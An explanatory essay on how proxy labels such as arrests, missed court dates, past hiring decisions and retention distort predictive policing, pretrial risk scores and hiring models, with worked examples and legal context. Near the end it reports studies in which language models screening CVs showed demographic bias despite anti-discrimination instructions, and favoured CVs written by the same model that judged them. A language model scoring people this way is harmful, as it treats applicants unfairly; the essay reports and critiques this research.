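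This is good evidence that replacing the analyst with the algorithm did not greatly change the ethnic mix of arrests, but it cannot show that either method was fair. If the analysts and the algorithm both relied on records that exaggerated crime in Latino areas, both would have sent officers there and the comparison would have found no difference. The paper notes that it does not test whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The comparison also could not detect extra stops and searches that did not end in arrest, although Brantingham and colleagues thought a large hidden increase was unlikely. Dividing arrests by reported crimes brings back the problem of unequal reporting.

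The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It lasted 167 to 239 days in each division and switched between the two methods from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. A non-significant result also does not rule out a modest difference, especially inside the boxes, where there were fewer arrests to compare. Brantingham and colleagues disclosed in the article that two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

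### Where deployed software sent patrols

Journalists later obtained PredPol's predictions. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the Los Angeles neighbourhoods where the software recommended the most patrol time were poorer and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, it favoured neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. Nobody had an independent count of the crimes, so it is unclear how much of this pattern came from biased records and how much from real differences in crime.

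The evidence that such patrols reduce crime is mixed. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, published in July 2026, reports that crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in two Atlanta zones that used PredPol in 2013 while rising elsewhere in the city. A randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In studies that measure success by reported crime, a change in residents' willingness to call the police can also look like a change in crime.

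Governments have not abandoned forecasting. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned some crime predictions about individuals, but the ban does not generally cover maps of places. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviews the evidence on forecasting demand for the police in England and Wales.

### Crimes that patrols rarely record

A burglary map would still omit fraud even if it were corrected for unreported burglaries. The three offences in the Los Angeles trial made up as much as 60 per cent of the city's serious crime, as the police classify it, but the forecasts did not cover the rest. A model trained on street crime also misses harms that an officer cannot see from a patrol car, such as an employer underpaying its staff or a broker deceiving a client.

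*White Collar Crime Risk Zones*, a working model released in 2017 by the magazine The New Inquiry, shows the effect of changing the outcome that a policing model predicts. In *Predicting Financial Crime*, Clifton, Lavigne and Tseng describe training it on cases of financial misconduct since 1964 from FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The inputs included the locations of investment advisers, liquor licences and tax-exempt organisations. The model estimated the risk of financial crime for small squares across the United States, and the paper illustrates it with a map of downtown Manhattan. Lavigne told BuzzFeed News that the project was "both a troll and totally sincere", and asked what would happen if police stopped and frisked White men in business suits.

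The paper reports 90.12 per cent accuracy, partly as a parody of commercial vendors' claims. That figure measures agreement with FINRA's records, which cover only discovered misconduct at the firms FINRA regulates. An employer who withholds wages will not normally appear in them. The model also places each crime at the offender's address, although the victims may live anywhere. Even so, its map of crime is no more arbitrary than one that leaves out financial crime altogether.

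Unlike with fraud, victims and neighbours do call the police about domestic abuse. But it usually happens indoors, where patrols will not see it, and the calls may not reflect how severe it is. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of women who had experienced violence from a partner. Among those with the lowest incomes, the severity of the violence did not predict whether anyone contacted the police, but it was a better predictor at higher incomes. A model that counted these calls could therefore miss some of the most dangerous homes in poor areas.

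The patrols can also cause harm that crime records omit. Lum and Isaac cite research linking heavy police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health, and warn that more contact with officers creates more opportunities for police violence. A force judged by recorded burglaries could improve its figures by stopping more people in the same few streets, just as PG&E could reduce ignitions by cutting off power to more customers. To weigh those harms, the force would have to record every stop and ask residents how the patrols affected them. For fraud and wage theft, it would need complaints and inspection records from other agencies, and assigning investigators would probably do more good than sending a patrol car.

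## Judging defendants: rearrest in place of reoffending

American courts use crime records to make predictions about individuals as well as places. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often with the help of a risk score. Pretrial tools estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019). Liu and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of the US population lives in places that use such tools. In 2016, judges in at least nine states also received risk scores at sentencing.

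The judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but the tools learn from arrests. Two people who would commit the same crimes can have different chances of arrest, and the one police are more likely to arrest will get the higher score.

### Why the COMPAS dispute stayed open

The best-known argument about these scores concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that rates defendants from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had new charges within two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats both medium and high scores as a warning.

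| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a recorded new offence | 51% | 39% |
| No recorded offence, but rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Recorded offence, but rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Rated medium or high, and had a recorded offence | 63% | 59% |

The third row is a share of the people with no recorded offence, the fourth is a share of those with one, and the last is a share of those rated medium or high. ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and other critics of that conclusion argued from the last row that the score was fair, because a medium or high rating meant about the same thing for both groups.

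Both sides had the arithmetic right. If p is the share of a group with a recorded offence, PPV the share of warnings that prove correct, FNR the share of recorded reoffenders rated low, and FPR the share of other defendants who get a warning, then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

When the base rate p differs between two groups, an imperfect score with equal positive predictive values cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. This result led to a large technical literature on which kind of equality matters most.

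All of these quantities depend on recorded offences. ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It based this on Northpointe's definition, a fingerprintable arrest with a charge and a court filing. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe measured crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

The Florida records are consistent with a score biased either against Black defendants or in their favour. Suppose police arrest 80 per cent of Black reoffenders and 65 per cent of White reoffenders, whatever their scores, and never arrest anyone who did not reoffend. Among defendants with a warning, the true reoffending rates would then be 79 per cent for Black defendants and 91 per cent for White defendants, so the score would be biased against Black defendants even by Northpointe's standard. The overall reoffending rates would be 64 and 61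 per cent, so most of the difference in p would disappear too. If the two arrest rates were swapped, the true rates among defendants with a warning would be 97 and 74 per cent, and the score would be biased in favour of Black defendants.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the common claim that making COMPAS fairer would make it less accurate and so endanger the public. They argue that a tool can become less accurate at predicting rearrest without becoming less accurate at predicting crime. That is correct, but whether a particular fairness correction helps depends on which group's offences are more likely to end in arrest. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most tests for racial bias in these tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, and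 that little research has measured the bias this causes.

The Florida data also have more ordinary faults. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400 cases. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn that researchers often use the data to demonstrate new methods without accounting for measurement errors or how courts operate.

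### Which violent crimes end in arrest

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. Some other evidence exists for violent crime, because victims often see the offender. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used incident reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The reports describe offenders whether or not police arrested anyone, so the researchers could calculate the share of known offences that led to an arrest. They kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

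| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence examined. For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, officers go looking for violations, and there is ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A label that combines all arrests, as ProPublica's did, may therefore overstate offending by some Black defendants and understate it by others.

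Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders for violent crime comes from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with White offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Across the 16 states, the average gap within a state was 6 percentage points for both kinds of assault, 11 for robbery and 2 for rape and murder.

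Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police forces may also differ in how they record crimes, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

After the researchers adjusted for details such as the use of a weapon and whether the victim knew the offender, the odds of arrest were about 27 per cent higher for White offenders in robberies and 3 to 4 per cent higher in assaults, with no significant difference for rape or murder. But these estimates changed with the mix of cases. For simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, being White seemed to lower an offender's chance of arrest. The effect of race varies too much for a developer to correct for it by multiplying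 every Black defendant's risk by the same factor.

The study's main limit is that it includes only crimes known to the police. The full chance of arrest has two parts:

P(arrest | offence) = P(police learn of it | offence) × P(arrest | police know)

The table has estimates for only the second part. Victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. Multiplying the previous section's reporting rates for assault (44 per cent when both people were Black and 25 to 33 per cent otherwise) by the arrest rates for simple assault gives an overall chance of arrest of about 19 per cent for Black offenders and 14 to 19 per cent for White offenders. This is a rough calculation because the numbers come from different studies and cover different incidents, but it shows that unequal reporting could close or reverse the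 gap. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate the offences missing from arrest records and the bias they cause in risk scores.

The data have other weaknesses. They count most Hispanic people as White, and some police forces may not have submitted incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

### How an extra input can make the score worse

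A developer might try to account for these differences by adding each defendant's place of residence as an input. In Tennessee, the model would learn that assaults in Memphis seldom lead to arrest. Its predictions of arrest would improve, but it would rate people in Memphis as less dangerous because police there make fewer arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when adding an input improves predictions of the label (here, arrest) but worsens predictions of the outcome of interest (here, reoffending).

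Let Y be rearrest and Y* reoffending. X stands for the inputs the model already has, such as age and earlier arrests, and Z for the new input. The simple model predicts S = E[Y | X] and the complex one predicts C = E[Y | X, Z]. Their difference, D = C − S, is the adjustment that the new input makes. Among people with the same X, these adjustments average zero, so expanding the squared error gives:

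E[(C − Y*)²] = E[(S − Y*)²] + E[D²] − 2E[D × Y*]

The same equation holds for rearrest, with Y in place of Y*. But C is by definition the average of Y given X and Z, so E[D × Y] equals E[D²], and the equation becomes:

E[(C − Y)²] = E[(S − Y)²] − E[D²]

The new input can therefore never make predictions of rearrest worse, given enough data. It makes predictions of reoffending worse whenever:

E[D × Y*] < ½ E[D²]

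This happens if the adjustment goes in the wrong direction, raising the scores of people who are less likely to reoffend, or if it goes in the right direction but is more than twice as large as it should be. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a simpler rule for models in which the prediction changes in proportion to the new input. Developers should leave the input out if, among people who are alike in other respects, it is correlated with arrest and offending in opposite directions.

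Neighbourhood can easily meet this condition. Suppose two groups of defendants are the same age and have two earlier arrests each, but one group comes from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other from a lightly policed one. Where police catch fewer offenders, a person usually has to commit more crimes to be arrested twice. The defendants from the lightly policed neighbourhood may therefore be more likely to offend again, even if both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

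| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 50 |
| Rearrested | 30 | 10 |
| Prediction without neighbourhood | 20% | 20% |
| Prediction with neighbourhood | 30% | 10% |

Adding the neighbourhood reduces the average squared error for rearrest from 0.16 to 0.15 but raises it for reoffending from 0.31 to 0.33. If a judge used the second model to detain the 100 people it rated riskiest, 40 of them would have reoffended, compared with an average of 45 if the judge chose 100 people at random. The neighbourhood would improve predictions of reoffending only if the reoffending rate in the heavily policed area exceeded the rate in the other area by more than 10 percentage points, half the gap in rearrest rates.

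The researchers illustrated the result with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and a second on those two factors plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending, which nobody had recorded. In the simulation, they varied the link between area and reoffending among people with the same age and arrest record. The simple model ranked defendants better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and the complex one did better when they were sufficiently more likely to. The simulation cannot show which assumption is true of the county.

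Their second test did have a measure of the outcome of interest. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data behind the 2019 study of care management to train two models to predict cost. One used 128 inputs, all on current health, and the other added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150. At every programme size tested, the model with fewer inputs enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

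### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Rearrest data omit offences that police do not record. Bail decisions also create selective labels, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them before trial, and the outcomes for the rest are missing.

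New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained their model on missed court dates. They call these "crime" for convenience, and the reductions in crime they report for the city are mostly reductions in missed court dates. Missed court dates depend less on policing than arrests do, but they include both people who forgot a hearing and people who fled, with no distinction between them.

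One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose judges detain every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the data do not include tattoos. The model would learn about young people only from those without tattoos, and would underestimate the risk of releasing those with them.

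Differences between judges offer a partial solution. In New York the judge who heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. A simulation started with the people the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and detained those the model rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. The stricter judges' extra detentions had reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent, while detaining the same number of people by predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent.

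This comparison works only for testing the effects of detaining more people. Even the most lenient judges detained 17.1 per cent of defendants, and we don't know what those people would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail at all, in which case no judge could release them and their outcomes would never be observed. The comparison would also mislead if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign of this. A model trained only on people released by the most lenient judges also predicted outcomes accurately for people released by stricter ones.

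To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, the researchers still had to fill in the missing outcomes. They calculated that the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or detain 42 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. When they assumed the worst case, that everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the model kept 58 per cent of the reduction in missed dates and 44 per cent of the reduction in detentions. In a later study, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported.

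Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct by race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, and the rest to differences in risk. Such methods estimate what the records would have contained if judges had released everyone, so they still miss offences that would have gone unrecorded.

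### What judges value besides the label

Even with complete records, a model could predict missed court dates better than judges do and still lead to worse decisions, because judges may have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. A judge might knowingly release someone who is likely to miss a hearing in order to keep a jail space for someone violent.

The researchers checked for this by looking at other outcomes. With the release rate unchanged, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1 per cent, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. The model therefore did not reduce missed court dates by allowing more rearrests, but the choice of label still mattered a great deal. A model trained on those three violent crimes would have reduced rearrests for them by 57.3 per cent, and would still have done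 better than the judges on missed court dates.

Racial equity is another possible aim. The main model would have slightly raised the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail, from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. But the researchers found that a ranking designed for this aim could reduce racial disparities, missed court dates and the jail population at the same time.

These checks are harder to make for sentencing. A sentence may also be meant to deter others or punish, and the judge may consider remorse, which the data do not measure. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that predicting reoffending better would not show that a model chooses better sentences.

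None of these models measures the harm done by jail itself. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that detention before trial harms families, makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment. They account for how many people are detained, by holding that number fixed or reducing it, but not for how much each person loses, so a defendant who would lose a job counts the same as one who would not.

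### The case for using arrests

Judges without a risk tool also rely on arrest records, so rejecting the tool does not remove the bias. Liu and colleagues note that the relevant comparison is between decisions made with and without the tool.

Supporters of arrest data can also reduce the bias by counting only arrests for violent crimes. Fogliato and colleagues summarise the evidence for this approach. In a national survey that includes unreported crimes, victims' descriptions of violent offenders roughly match the racial make-up of the people police arrest. Earlier studies also found that police arrest White violent offenders at least as often as Black ones, and officers have less discretion over arrests for violence than for minor offences. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) compared a federal risk tool's scores with later arrests. The study covered about 34,000 offenders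 and found higher average scores among Black offenders, but did not attribute the difference to bias, according to ProPublica.

Arrest rates can differ greatly between places and crimes even when their averages match across races. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, police made an arrest in roughly a quarter of rapes but about 70 per cent of murders. A model trained on arrests for all violent crimes may therefore underestimate the danger from sex offenders. The researchers suggest either correcting for this or predicting one type of crime at a time.

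Narrower labels also leave fewer positive cases to learn from. In New York, 25.8 per cent of released defendants had a new arrest before their case ended, but only 3.7 per cent had one for a violent crime and 1.9 per cent for murder, rape or robbery. In Florida, 20 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime had a new charge for one. Arrests for serious violence are probably a fairer basis than all arrests for comparing Black and White defendants, but a poor one for comparing a defendant in Memphis with one in Nashville.

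### What European law prohibits

The European Union restricts some predictions about individuals however accurate they are. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person, or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict the risk that they will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. It took effect on 2 February 2025 and remains in force in 2026.

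The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence and level of debt among the relevant characteristics. A score that predicted crime from a person's address and debts alone would therefore be illegal, but one that also used verified facts about a crime might not be. The Act regulates other tools that police use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk systems, but does not ban them.

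Article 5 concerns the basis for a prediction and does not mention the label, so a tool outside the ban can still be trained to treat arrests as crimes.

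## Hiring: past selections and ratings in place of job performance

Employers see outcomes only for the people they hire, just as judges see them only for the defendants they release. Employers also have no agreed measure of an employee's success, so anyone who builds a hiring model has to choose one from the personnel records. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of American, British and German employers in which 94 per cent used automated tools to filter or rank applicants. Some of these tools only check a CV against the listed requirements, but a growing number predict how suitable the applicant is.

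### The usual outcomes and their faults

Personnel psychologists, who studied hiring long before machine learning, call a measure of job success a criterion. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the job and contaminated if it includes things outside the job. The commonly used criteria are both deficient and contaminated.

| Proxy outcome | What it captures | What contaminates it | What it leaves out |
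|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Recruiters' opinion of an applicant | Recruiters' tastes and prejudices | How anyone did the job; good workers the firm turned away |
| Supervisor ratings | A manager's view of months of work | Favouritism, prejudice, strict or lenient marking | Work the manager does not see; bullying by a favourite |
| Sales | Revenue | Territory, product, quality of leads | Help given to colleagues; pressure on customers |
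| Length of stay | Savings on replacing staff | Bad managers, family duties, other job openings | Quality of work; the reason someone left |
| Salary | What the firm agreed to pay | Bargaining, existing pay gaps | Good work in badly paid posts |

Length of stay is a deficient criterion that can hide a harm. Suppose a firm hires 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at the job. Within a year, 20 of each leave for ordinary reasons, and a manager's harassment drives out another 15 women. The records show that 80 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women stayed, so a model trained on them will learn to rate men higher. If the firm follows the model and then hires 160 men and 40 women, the share of recruits who stay will rise from 72.5 to 77 per cent. The firm will appear to be choosing better people even though the manager still works there. Because the manager has stayed, the same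 criterion also counts the manager as a successful hire.

Supervisor ratings are a more direct measure of good work, but supervisors often disagree. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This means that two supervisors share only roughly half of the variation in their ratings, and even that half may partly reflect a common prejudice rather than performance.

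Measured performance also differs between groups. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) found that White workers scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than Black workers on average. That gap could come from prejudiced raters, unequal training and assignments, or real differences in performance, and the average alone doesn't show how much each contributes. In some cases there is better evidence of error, such as research cited by Li and colleagues which found that managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men.

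### St George's: a program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. He studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants and wrote rules to imitate their grading. In 1979 the program and the staff graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. Franglen wrote the rules himself, so the program was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he judged it as engineers judge a trained model, by how well it reproduced recorded decisions.

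Those decisions had disadvantaged women and people with non-European names. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and a non-European name could add 15 points. Being a woman added three on average. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020), Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, describes asking an administrator in November 1986 to change the sex and race on an application open on the screen. The score was 19 for a White man and 37 for a non-White woman. The 18-point difference, the sum of the two penalties, was enough to turn an interview into a rejection.

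Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. A minister told Parliament that the commission had published its findings in February 1988 and that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, 1988). *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

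Franglen's comparison with the staff could not have exposed the problem, since the staff had the same bias. The school's intake did not reveal it either, because about 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. But many of them had got in through clearing, which fills the remaining places after exam results come out. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37 per cent of the school's non-White entrants came this way, compared with 11 per cent of White entrants. The exam results did not depend on the selectors' opinions, and they suggest that the first sift had been rejecting capable people.

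The inquiry established discrimination but not how well either the program or the staff picked future doctors, which would have required following the students' later work. Scrapping the program also left in place the human decision-making it had copied. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, and a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. A model trained on those decisions would probably have reproduced the penalty for non-European surnames.

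### Amazon: a famous case with an unknown label

Most of what is known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014 and eventually had 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models gave applicants one to five stars and learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

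Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

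Dastin does not say what outcome the models were trained to predict. If the label was whether Amazon had hired someone, the penalty for "women's" would suggest that the company had hired women less often than men with similar CVs. But if the models scored CVs by their similarity to earlier ones, the shortage of women among past applicants could have produced the penalty even if Amazon had treated every applicant fairly. The published evidence therefore does not prove that the models learned from prejudiced hiring decisions, although people often cite the case as proof of this.

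*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites both cases and proposes a check for whether a model predicts something like race or sex better than the outcome it is meant to predict.

### Applicants nobody interviewed

*Hiring as Exploration* studies hiring models that can learn only from the people a firm chose to interview. The data cover 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their applications, and about 10 per cent of interviews led to a hire. The researchers defined a good applicant as one the firm would hire after an interview, so they had no outcome for the 95 per cent who were not interviewed.

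Some developers avoid this gap by predicting whether recruiters would grant an interview, which is the same kind of label used at St George's. Others count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failed candidate. Li and colleagues rejected both methods because a recruiter's decision doesn't show whether that decision was good. They trained their models only on interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on applications from 2018 and 2019.

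The first model used ordinary supervised learning and chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

Score(x) = Ê[Y | x] + 1.96 × B(x)

Here Ê[Y | x] is the predicted chance that the firm would hire someone with characteristics x, and B(x) is larger for people unlike those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12 per cent and a B of 0.01, and another has 10 per cent and 0.05. The first model ranks the first applicant higher. The second model gives them scores of about 0.14 and 0.20, so it selects the second applicant for an interview, partly to collect data on how such people do. Both models updated their predictions as new results came in.

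| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | With uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The two hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. The researchers used the results of similar applicants who were. If recruiters had interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain type, each interviewed applicant counted as 20. This method works only if recruiters did not use information missing from the data to identify good applicants.

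There are reasons to think they did not. Recruiters never met the applicants at this stage and saw little that the data left out. The firm also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, like the judges in New York. If the strict recruiters had been spotting talent that the data missed, the people they chose should have done better in interviews, but they did no better. Among applicants who were interviewed, the firm hired 17 to 20 per cent of those whom only the supervised model favoured and 5 to 8 per cent of those whom only the recruiters were predicted to favour. The direction of the result is therefore well supported, but the exact figure of 27 per cent is less certain, because the second model deliberately chose unusual applicants and the firm had interviewed few people like them.

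Exploration fills in some missing labels but does not correct biased ones. At this firm, interviewers graded candidates partly on "cultural fit" and then voted. If they underrated Black candidates, extra interviews would add more unfair rejections to the data. The exploration bonus shrinks as the model gathers results, so the model would eventually learn to avoid the kinds of candidates it had been exploring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' bias may affect the outcome they measure, and interpret their results as improvements by the firm's own standards.

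The researchers also looked at job performance after hiring, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among them, the people recruiters would have been most likely to interview tended to get slightly lower ratings. The models' scores mostly correlated positively with ratings, though some of these correlations could easily be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers, but the group is too small and too selected to show that the models would find better workers.

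### Language models that read applications

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to judge a CV without training it on their own records. There may be no hiring label in that case, which leaves researchers with no obvious outcome to test against. Many studies instead use pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this approach in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the opposite of the bias reported at Amazon. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but no longer prevented the bias.

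These studies assume that two people with the same qualifications deserve the same score. This is a sound test of whether a name affects the result, but a model could pass it by giving both people the same wrong score, or by overvaluing polished prose in every CV. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a bias of this kind in simulated hiring, where applicants whose CVs were written by the same language model that judged them were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

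A few studies use outcomes from real jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers and 17 per cent more people still in the job after 30 days. These results are useful to an employer with high turnover, but job offers and retention are both proxies for job performance (the first and fourth in the table above), and 30 days is a short time to judge anyone's work.

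### The case for automated screening

Employers who use these tools compare them with overworked recruiters. The firm in *Hiring as Exploration* received about 200 applications per opening, and a study of software hiring found that recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. *Hiring as Exploration* also cites research in which recruiters at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. A model can use more information and apply the same rule to everyone without fatigue. Kevin Parker, then chief executive of the video-interview company HireVue, told Reuters in 2018 that automation helped firms look beyond their usual recruiting networks.

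The comparison with recruiters is fair, and the recruiters did badly in the data from *Hiring as Exploration*. But a consistent rule helps only if it is a good one. An audit of one CV-screening model, also cited by Li and colleagues, found that it most strongly favoured applicants who were named Jared and had played high school lacrosse. Franglen hoped his program would make selection more consistent, and it consistently penalised women and applicants with non-European names.

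### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

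For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 20 of each would do it well. A perfect tool would select those 40 people and have an impact ratio of 1. A lottery that picks 20 men and 20 women would also have a ratio of 1, although only about eight of the 40 people it picks would do the job well. The audit cannot distinguish the two because the ratio is calculated from selection rates and not from job performance. A low ratio is also ambiguous. If 30 of the men and 20 of the women would do the job well, perhaps because more of the men had relevant training, a perfect tool would have a ratio of 0.67.

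Selection rates are still worth publishing because a large gap can prompt an investigation. They might have exposed the program at St George's years earlier if the school had known its applicants' race. To learn whether a score measures ability, an auditor would have to compare it with later job performance, but ratings, sales and length of stay are all flawed measures of that performance. The audit also does not cover age or disability. Employers risk civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

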